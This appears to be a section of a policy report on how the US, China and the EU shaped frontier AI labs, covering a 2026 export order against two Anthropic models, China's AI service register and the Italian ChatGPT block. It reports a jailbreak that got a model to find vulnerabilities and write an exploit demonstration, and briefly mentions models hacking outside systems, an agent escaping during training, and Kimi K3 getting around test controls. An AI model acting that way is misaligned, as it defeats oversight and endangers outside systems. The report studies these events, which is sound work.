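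The New York Times gave the critics an example on the day of the signing, when it reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team, the accord's second layer, can't do much if executives ignore it. The board committee is supposed to deal with this problem, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how independent the directors are. The public also seems skeptical of the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken nine days before the signing, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

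Some critics also see the accord as cover for avoiding a law. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, came close to confirming this when he praised the industry's "statement of principles" on the White House driveway and committed to no legislation. But the Senate talks had stalled and Cruz had objected to Warner's bill before the accord came out, so at most it gave Congress another reason to wait. The threat of a law may also have given the companies a reason to sign. And they knew that this administration could do more than ask, since in June it had used an export order to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

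## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised to work more closely with the government.

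### The voluntary review of 2 June

Ten days before the order that took the models offline, Trump had set up a voluntary review of advanced models by executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order was titled in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design the review. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

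The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. But that sentence limits only the review, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Commerce could therefore demand a licence ten days later without breaking the executive order, although AI companies had good reason to think the government had ruled licences out.

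### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had already spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports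 that on 10 June Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that such tests found too dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the White House. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Amodei had a series of tense calls on Friday 12 June with officials including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The administration says it asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

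Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Until further notice, the company had to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to a "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

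### Export controls and the "is-informed" letter

The United States controls exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau keeps a list of controlled items, and a company may need a licence to export one, depending on the item, the destination and the customer.

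Under US law, sharing something within the country can count as exporting it. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague from India who is in the country on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Lawyers call it a "deemed export". US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the engineer could show the code to a colleague with a green card.

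The bureau can also write privately to a company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular item. This "is-informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and they often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it applied to an AI model and to every foreign person in the world.

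### Why Americans lost access too

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company could not have complied just by blocking foreign internet addresses.

Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests reach a model through other software, such as a company's internal tools or autonomous agents. A sales program in Chicago might pass on a question from a colleague in Toronto, and Anthropic would see only the program. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, shutting out everyone was the safest option.

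Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the directive. If the company becomes able to sort its users by nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners while leaving Americans with access. Such an order would do less damage in the United States, so a government might be more willing to issue it.

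### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but gave no specific evidence. Most public information about the underlying problem comes from Anthropic and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who defended the order.

The problem was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the result as making a cyber weapon operable.

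Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own older Claude Opus 4.8 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit demonstration. The company distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a class of harmful behaviours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent every narrow one. It argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

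About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter. They wrote that its models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

Anthropic has published evidence on the Amazon finding, and the government has released none. But the company was testing its own product with a great deal of money at stake, and its comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers did. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, only safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general use. An official who learned of one gap could reasonably worry about others. That is a good reason to examine the safeguards quickly, but a much weaker reason to lock out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom, as Rozenshtein observes, might have been needed to fix the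 problem.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. Within two weeks, however, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a new model as well. That suggests officials were worried about the technology, though they may also have wanted to punish Anthropic.

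### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that an export order on a model might control.

| What the order controls | Whom it affects | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly the lab's foreign staff, because the weights stay on its servers | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
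| Dangerous outputs, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who could obtain those outputs | Arguably, if the output is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because remote use of software has not usually counted as an export |

Lutnick's order was of the third kind. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

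A deemed export requires the "release" of technology. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but never see the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that foreign labs could copy a model's abilities through distillation, and finds it weak. A skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat showing that program to a foreigner as a deemed export.

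The letter's legal grounds were also narrower than the order. One was a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order also restricted users such as Canadian lawyers and British hospitals. The other was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

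The order was not plainly unlawful, despite these serious doubts. Rozenshtein found at least a plausible legal framework for it, and Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models' abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing foreign military use. Legion, an American legal technology company, sued on 23 June after its Canadian staff lost access to Fable. Anthropic negotiated instead. The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, leaving open whether it was lawful.

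### The exemptions and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also applied to foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. It did not cover Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos but far more users. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

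Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), his letter cited three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

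Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

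The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside official testers, and provide computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The four draft criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. A shared scale would give officials and companies a clearer starting point in the next dispute, though they could still disagree about the scores.

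### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model.

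OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and said a wider release would follow within weeks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

The government did not use a legal order this time, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. HSF Kramer therefore questions how voluntary the new review is, and Fortune (2026) describes the system as effectively a licensing regime that the government officially denies having. That description seems fair for June, when officials decided who could use three new models, although companies could not look up what they had to do to qualify. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing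 Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) likewise argues that the United States lacks a trusted, standard process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies when it finds problems.

### What the government changed

The effect on release is very clear in Anthropic's case. The company withdrew two models within hours of the letter, objected publicly, lost business while they were offline, and restored Fable the day after the controls ended. It would not have withdrawn them without the order. OpenAI's case is a little less clear, because the company also gave its own uncertainty about GPT-5.6's abilities as a reason for releasing it in stages. But it plainly disliked limiting the first stage to organisations whose names it had shared with the government.

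The new classifier is strong evidence that the government influenced how Anthropic altered its product. Anthropic considered the Amazon technique a borderline case that revealed nothing dangerous and, by the administration's account, refused on 12 June to fix it. Two weeks of pressure led to a fix that made the product slightly worse for programmers. The classifier also affects how people can use the product, since some requests that Fable would have answered in early June now go to a weaker model.

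How much testing changed is less clear. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years, and officials had examined Fable before its release. The company says its June commitments combine this work with new proposals. Its promises of staff, computing power and earlier access to safeguards probably go beyond its earlier work, but the executive order of 2 June had already asked labs for something similar, so Anthropic might have offered part of this anyway.

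There is no public sign that the order changed training. The underlying model is essentially the same as before, according to Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban*. Anthropic did train the new classifier, but it is separate from the model. The order could have disrupted the development of later models by keeping foreign researchers away from Mythos, but the exemption of 26 June ended that risk after two weeks. Labs might also respond over time by training models to be less capable at hacking or to refuse more often. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such a change and even more trouble tracing it to this order.

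### Access that another government can withdraw

Foreign users were not involved in the dispute and had no say in how it ended. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The order came just before a G7 summit in France, and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

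*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two researchers at the University of Surrey, turns this complaint into an argument about national security. It starts from the claim that frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used one of the company's models to attack about thirty organisations, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per attempt. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws first, but only if they have access to the models.

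Nearly all countries have to get frontier AI models from the United States or China, which control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to an estimate cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. The June order showed that a government can cut off this supply without notice, published criteria or an exception for allies. Customers who used Fable through the big cloud companies lost it at the same time as everyone else, so buying from a different seller did not protect them. The US government could also restore access selectively, as it did on 26 June, which would let it demand something in return. A country could lose its best defensive tools while attackers could still misuse ordinary accounts or run open-weight models.

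More spending would only partly help. Britain has strong AI researchers and is expanding its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country like this can afford to run and test models but not to match the leaders. They want such countries to negotiate standing guarantees of access, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. Without credible guarantees, they expect expensive duplication. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States could cut off its access to GPS in a crisis.

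They answer three objections. The first is that export controls on software always leak, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They agree that the controls may eventually fail, but say a country could still go months or years without the best models before then. The second is that AI's hacking abilities may level off, which would make older models good enough. They think this is possible but too risky to plan on. The third is that the June 2026 order was an aberration. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works.

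The first step of their argument is the least secure. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that basic failings, such as outdated software, still account for most successful attacks, and that a poor country would gain more from fixing these than from training a model. The harm they report from the shutdown is commercial, with businesses stopping work halfway through a task. They also acknowledge generalising from a single case. Still, the June order showed that a foreign government can remove access in an evening, whether that access is already vital to defence or only useful.

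Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the dispute was between Washington and an American company, and Americans lost access too. But losing access by accident would harm a hospital or power company that relied on one of the models just as much as being cut off deliberately. The labs' foreign revenue gives them a reason to resist such orders, but Anthropic had that reason in June and still complied within hours.

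Events after the withdrawal give some support to the reply about aberrations. Although Commerce no longer required a licence for Mythos 5, Anthropic at first restored the model only to approved American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping the most powerful models from allies.

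## China's ethics norms and compulsory registration of AI services

China, the other host state, relies on a standing procedure, whereas the American order of June 2026 covered two models and lasted 18 days. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to assess the service's security and file it with the internet regulator. China had also published ethical norms in 2021, which, much like Australia's principles, carried no penalties.

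### The norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021, China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee issued six general principles and 18 specific norms for anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The principles cover human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, accountability and ethical literacy. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the committee's announcement, presents the principles and norms as a response to public concern about matters such as privacy and bias. Its translators at Georgetown University add that the document mentions no punishments and specifies no means of enforcement.

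The Chinese central government's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is fairly concrete about human control. It says people should be able to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from it or stop the system at any time. The first norm for research is self-discipline, which means developers should examine their own work and avoid research that violates ethics. Companies may also write more detailed norms for themselves.

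Binding rules followed quickly, but they seem to extend China's existing control of the internet to a new technology more than they turn its AI principles into law. Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or products a person sees, took effect on 1 March 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. In July 2023 seven Chinese central government agencies issued the rules that matter most for frontier labs, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The agencies cited laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress as their basis. They did not cite the ethical norms, although the measures include some of the same ideas, such as better training data and less discrimination.

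China's ethics norms did lead to a review procedure, though more slowly. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces it from a 2022 policy on science and technology ethics, through trial rules on ethics review in 2023, to trial rules specifically for AI in April 2026. The institution doing the work has the main responsibility for reviewing it. A review before a project starts could affect training earlier than any other Chinese rule, because reviewers could object before a lab has used any computing power. But a lab that reviews itself is under the same commercial pressure as before, and the AI rules are only eight months old.

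### How a service gets onto the register

The 2023 measures don't apply to a chatbot used only by a Chinese company's own staff, because they exempt research and development that does not serve the public in mainland China. They apply once the company offers the chatbot to the public there, directly or through other companies' software. The company must then file with regulators if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures don't define this phrase, but a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people would probably qualify.

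When training a model, the company must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. It must also take steps to make its data more accurate and diverse, and give clear instructions to the people who label the data.

The next step is the security assessment. A national standards committee published the criteria for it in March 2024, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The committee's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* covers the training data, the model and the safety measures around it. A national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. According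 to the compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions, this standard sets out 31 categories of risk and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a library of at least 10,000 keywords.

The standard also has a 5 percent threshold for contaminated training data. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, an October 2023 draft required companies to blacklist any source if more than 5 percent of its material was illegal or inappropriate, even if the rest was acceptable. The standard is officially a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have trouble passing an assessment based on it.

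The Hangzhou company then files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and its generative service with the provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The company runs the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, and officials decide whether the service goes on the register. They can also inspect the service and require the company to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. This gives them a much more detailed view of training than a published safety plan would.

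A filing works rather like a licence, though it is not formally one, since the measures deal with permits separately. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), an app already online should display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so a product without a number is easy to spot. Officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation, and can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

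The duties continue after launch. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, remove the content, correct the fault, for example by further training, and report the matter. As written, the measures therefore cover all five points of influence.

### What the totals show

The regulator publishes running totals. Products that only call on a model already filed register separately with a local office.

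| Date | Services filed | Products registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Of the first 302 services in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, 64 date from before 2024 and 238 from 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 more in 2025, and 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026. The filing procedure has not stopped companies from launching products.

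The list also extends well beyond frontier models. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that it includes DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. But the latest batch also has three services that run on phones. Foreign companies file too. According to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple had completed a filing to bring its AI features to tablets and laptops.

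The totals count only completed filings, not applications that officials refused or sent back until the company changed its model. Those applications would be the best evidence of how much the procedure affects release.

### Labels and enforcement

Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-made content under a standard that, unlike the one for security assessments, is mandatory. It requires a visible label and hidden data inside the file. A company can add both after the model has produced a picture, so the rule mainly affects how models are used rather than how they are trained.

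Labelling has nevertheless been a focus of enforcement, which became stricter in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) names the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI among the apps that the regulator punished for labelling violations. In July the regulator reported that, in the first phase of a wider campaign, it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Three months later the register had only 2,200 entries of both kinds, so most of those products can't have had their own entry. The campaign probably targeted mainly small operators rather than frontier labs.

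Rules on AI that imitates human company also took effect in July. One service of that kind completed its filing in September or October.

### Measured effects on political content

The 2023 measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid them to produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Zou and Zhang, who study media and technology law, regard content safety as the measures' particular focus. Outsiders can check the results by asking the models questions.

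In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia for censorship. They asked the models about a broad range of political figures in all six official languages of the United Nations. They distinguished hard censorship, which is a refusal, an error message or a canned denial, from soft censorship, which is an answer that omits or plays down something important. They found some censorship in models from every region, mostly tailored to the audience in the provider's own country. Models usually showed only one kind.

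*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek's answers, found few outright refusals but a good deal of omission and government-friendly framing. The audit measured numerically how similar the answers were to those expected, and compared the reasoning the model displays with its final answers. Mismatches were most noticeable when a question mentioned the Chinese government or used language that could mobilise people. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned the relevant facts in pre-training and then learned in post-training to leave them out.

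Other evidence also points to training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, cites work by Naseh and colleagues showing that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from R1. A filter on DeepSeek's website could not explain this, because the filter is not part of the downloadable weights. People abroad who build on Chinese open-weight models may therefore get some of the censorship too. The methods also seem to be getting less obvious. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), whose test material includes pictures censored from the Chinese internet, describes image-interpreting models that increasingly reframe sensitive subjects instead of refusing to discuss them.

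These studies compare models from different countries, not Chinese models before and after August 2023, so they can't isolate the effect of the register. A 2017 law and rules from 2020 already required companies in China to filter online content. A model trained on censored Chinese websites may also pick up the official view without any instruction from its developer. That explains slanted answers better than refusals, which a developer normally has to train into a model or add with a filter. Developers also have little commercial reason to make a product less informative about their own country's politics. The Chinese state has therefore very probably changed how labs train and alter models, which is more than any other measure described so far has demonstrably done. How much of the change began with the 2023 measures is unknown.

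### Thinner duties on dangerous abilities

The same measures do not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Their ban on content that endangers national security could cover some of these risks, but it applies to what a public service produces. It would not cover an agent that escaped during internal training, as OpenAI's did before it entered the Medicare portal, though other Chinese laws might.

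Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a safety framework, issued in September 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance, that included the possibility that a future AI could obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. A third version, in September 2026, extended the framework to agents and open-source models, according to Mills. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", almost the same wording as the 2021 norms.

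Joint guidelines on agents from May 2026 come closest to setting a specific duty. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. But a duty to improve is hard to enforce without a level to reach. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and The Straits Times reports no proposal for independent monitors inside the labs. In August, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute caught Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, getting around the controls of a test environment.

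This contrast affects what other governments can learn from China. Officials can easily check a chatbot's answer about Taiwan, and the state has decades of practice at policing speech on such topics. Checking whether a model can plan a cyberattack, or whether it behaves differently during testing, matters less to censors and takes skills that every government is still acquiring.

### Industrial aims and the companies' part

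China's case can support the view that a national government can shape models closely if the labs are under its jurisdiction and it can inspect their data and shut down their services. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) takes roughly this view, describing political requirements as increasingly part of how AI systems are designed and run.

But the government also wants these companies to succeed. The 2023 measures give development and security equal weight, encourage work on domestic chips and algorithms, and promise more public data for training. The exemption for internal research serves the same purpose. At a press conference on 31 July 2026, the national planning agency compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The agency listed innovation first among its next steps, then applications and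 new companies, and faster progress on an AI law last. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) presents the capital's more than 200 registered models, 30 percent of the national total, as a source of industrial pride.

Companies can also advise on the rules. The specialists behind the 2021 norms asked for opinions, the standards committee put its 2023 draft out for public comment, and the measures encourage companies to work with the state on preventing risks. It is harder to show that officials followed the advice they asked for. The 5 percent threshold and the 31 risks appear in both the 2023 draft and the 2025 standard, so on those points industry either failed to weaken the rules or never tried. Companies may have had more success elsewhere, but if a lab helped to write a duty it could easily meet, the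 final text would show little sign of it.

The government's industrial aims seem to limit what it demands rather than its power to enforce those demands. It has been strict about political content, where compliance does little to set a lab back in the race with American companies. It has been more cautious about restricting abilities that also make a model valuable, although security officials have their own reasons to worry about hacking.

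A comprehensive AI law could change that balance. China does not yet have a nationwide law specifically on AI, but in November 2026 its planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The agency also plans safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), but it has not published a text or timetable for them. The next rules to affect AI training may instead concern data. On 26 November the National Data Administration published a draft with twelve measures, according to 高's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). The draft would support the lawful use of data for training, encourage companies to pay for that data, and set up controls on risks from the output of AI companies' systems.

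## The European Union's AI Act and Italy's block on ChatGPT

The European Union has no frontier lab to inspect, so it can influence the companies that run such labs mainly by setting conditions for selling to its roughly 450 million people. An early test came in spring 2023, when an Italian regulator blocked ChatGPT under data protection law. The EU's AI Act goes much further. It has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

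### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there. The Garante based the order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis, such as consent, for any use of personal data. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the authority objected mainly that OpenAI had not told people enough about what it did with their data and had no adequate legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models.

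Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, lists the Garante's conditions for ChatGPT's return. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain its use of data and ask users in Italy their age. It had to stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. It also had to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves, and object to the use of their data even if they had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had until 30 September to introduce a system for verifying ages.

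ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy and added a way to have inaccurate information erased. OpenAI had also created a form that let all European users keep their chats out of its training data. It gave some of the new privacy information to users outside Europe too, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

These changes pass the counterfactual test fairly easily, because OpenAI made them within four weeks of losing a market and offered the form only in Europe. But they had very little effect on the models. OpenAI did not have to retrain or withdraw a model. The form affected the data for future training, and only for people who filled it in. Citing legitimate interest instead of a contract does not by itself change a model.

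Italy also had more leverage than its own market gave it. Regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened investigations that spring, and Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. OpenAI could have left the Italian market, but losing the whole EU would have cost it much more.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says this wider pressure led OpenAI to set up a European base. The block's part in that is doubtful, because OpenAI said in the later court case that it had formed its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order.

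### The fine and the Rome court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It accused the company of training its models without first identifying a legal basis, failing to report the March 2023 breach to the authority, poorly explaining how it used data, and having no system to check users' ages. The Garante also said OpenAI had not run the information campaign it had ordered in April 2023.

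The Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), is about which country's regulator could decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority in cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had notified the company of the charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The court held that an authority must be competent on the day it makes its final decision, so the Garante should have sent the file to the Irish authority.

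Legal scholars object in *Establish, Then Escape?* that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, in which case no authority could punish that conduct. They give the example of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which has no base in the EU and faces about a dozen separate investigations. By the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open an office in one country and escape investigation by all the others. The scholars seem right that the reasoning would allow this, but the ruling came from a court of first instance, and they think the question may need to go to the EU's top court.

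No other European authority has issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. Regulators achieved more without fines, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In June 2024 the authority in Ireland, a country of about five million people, persuaded Meta to delay training on public posts by European adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta waited nearly a year, then resumed with clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

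### What Italian programmers did

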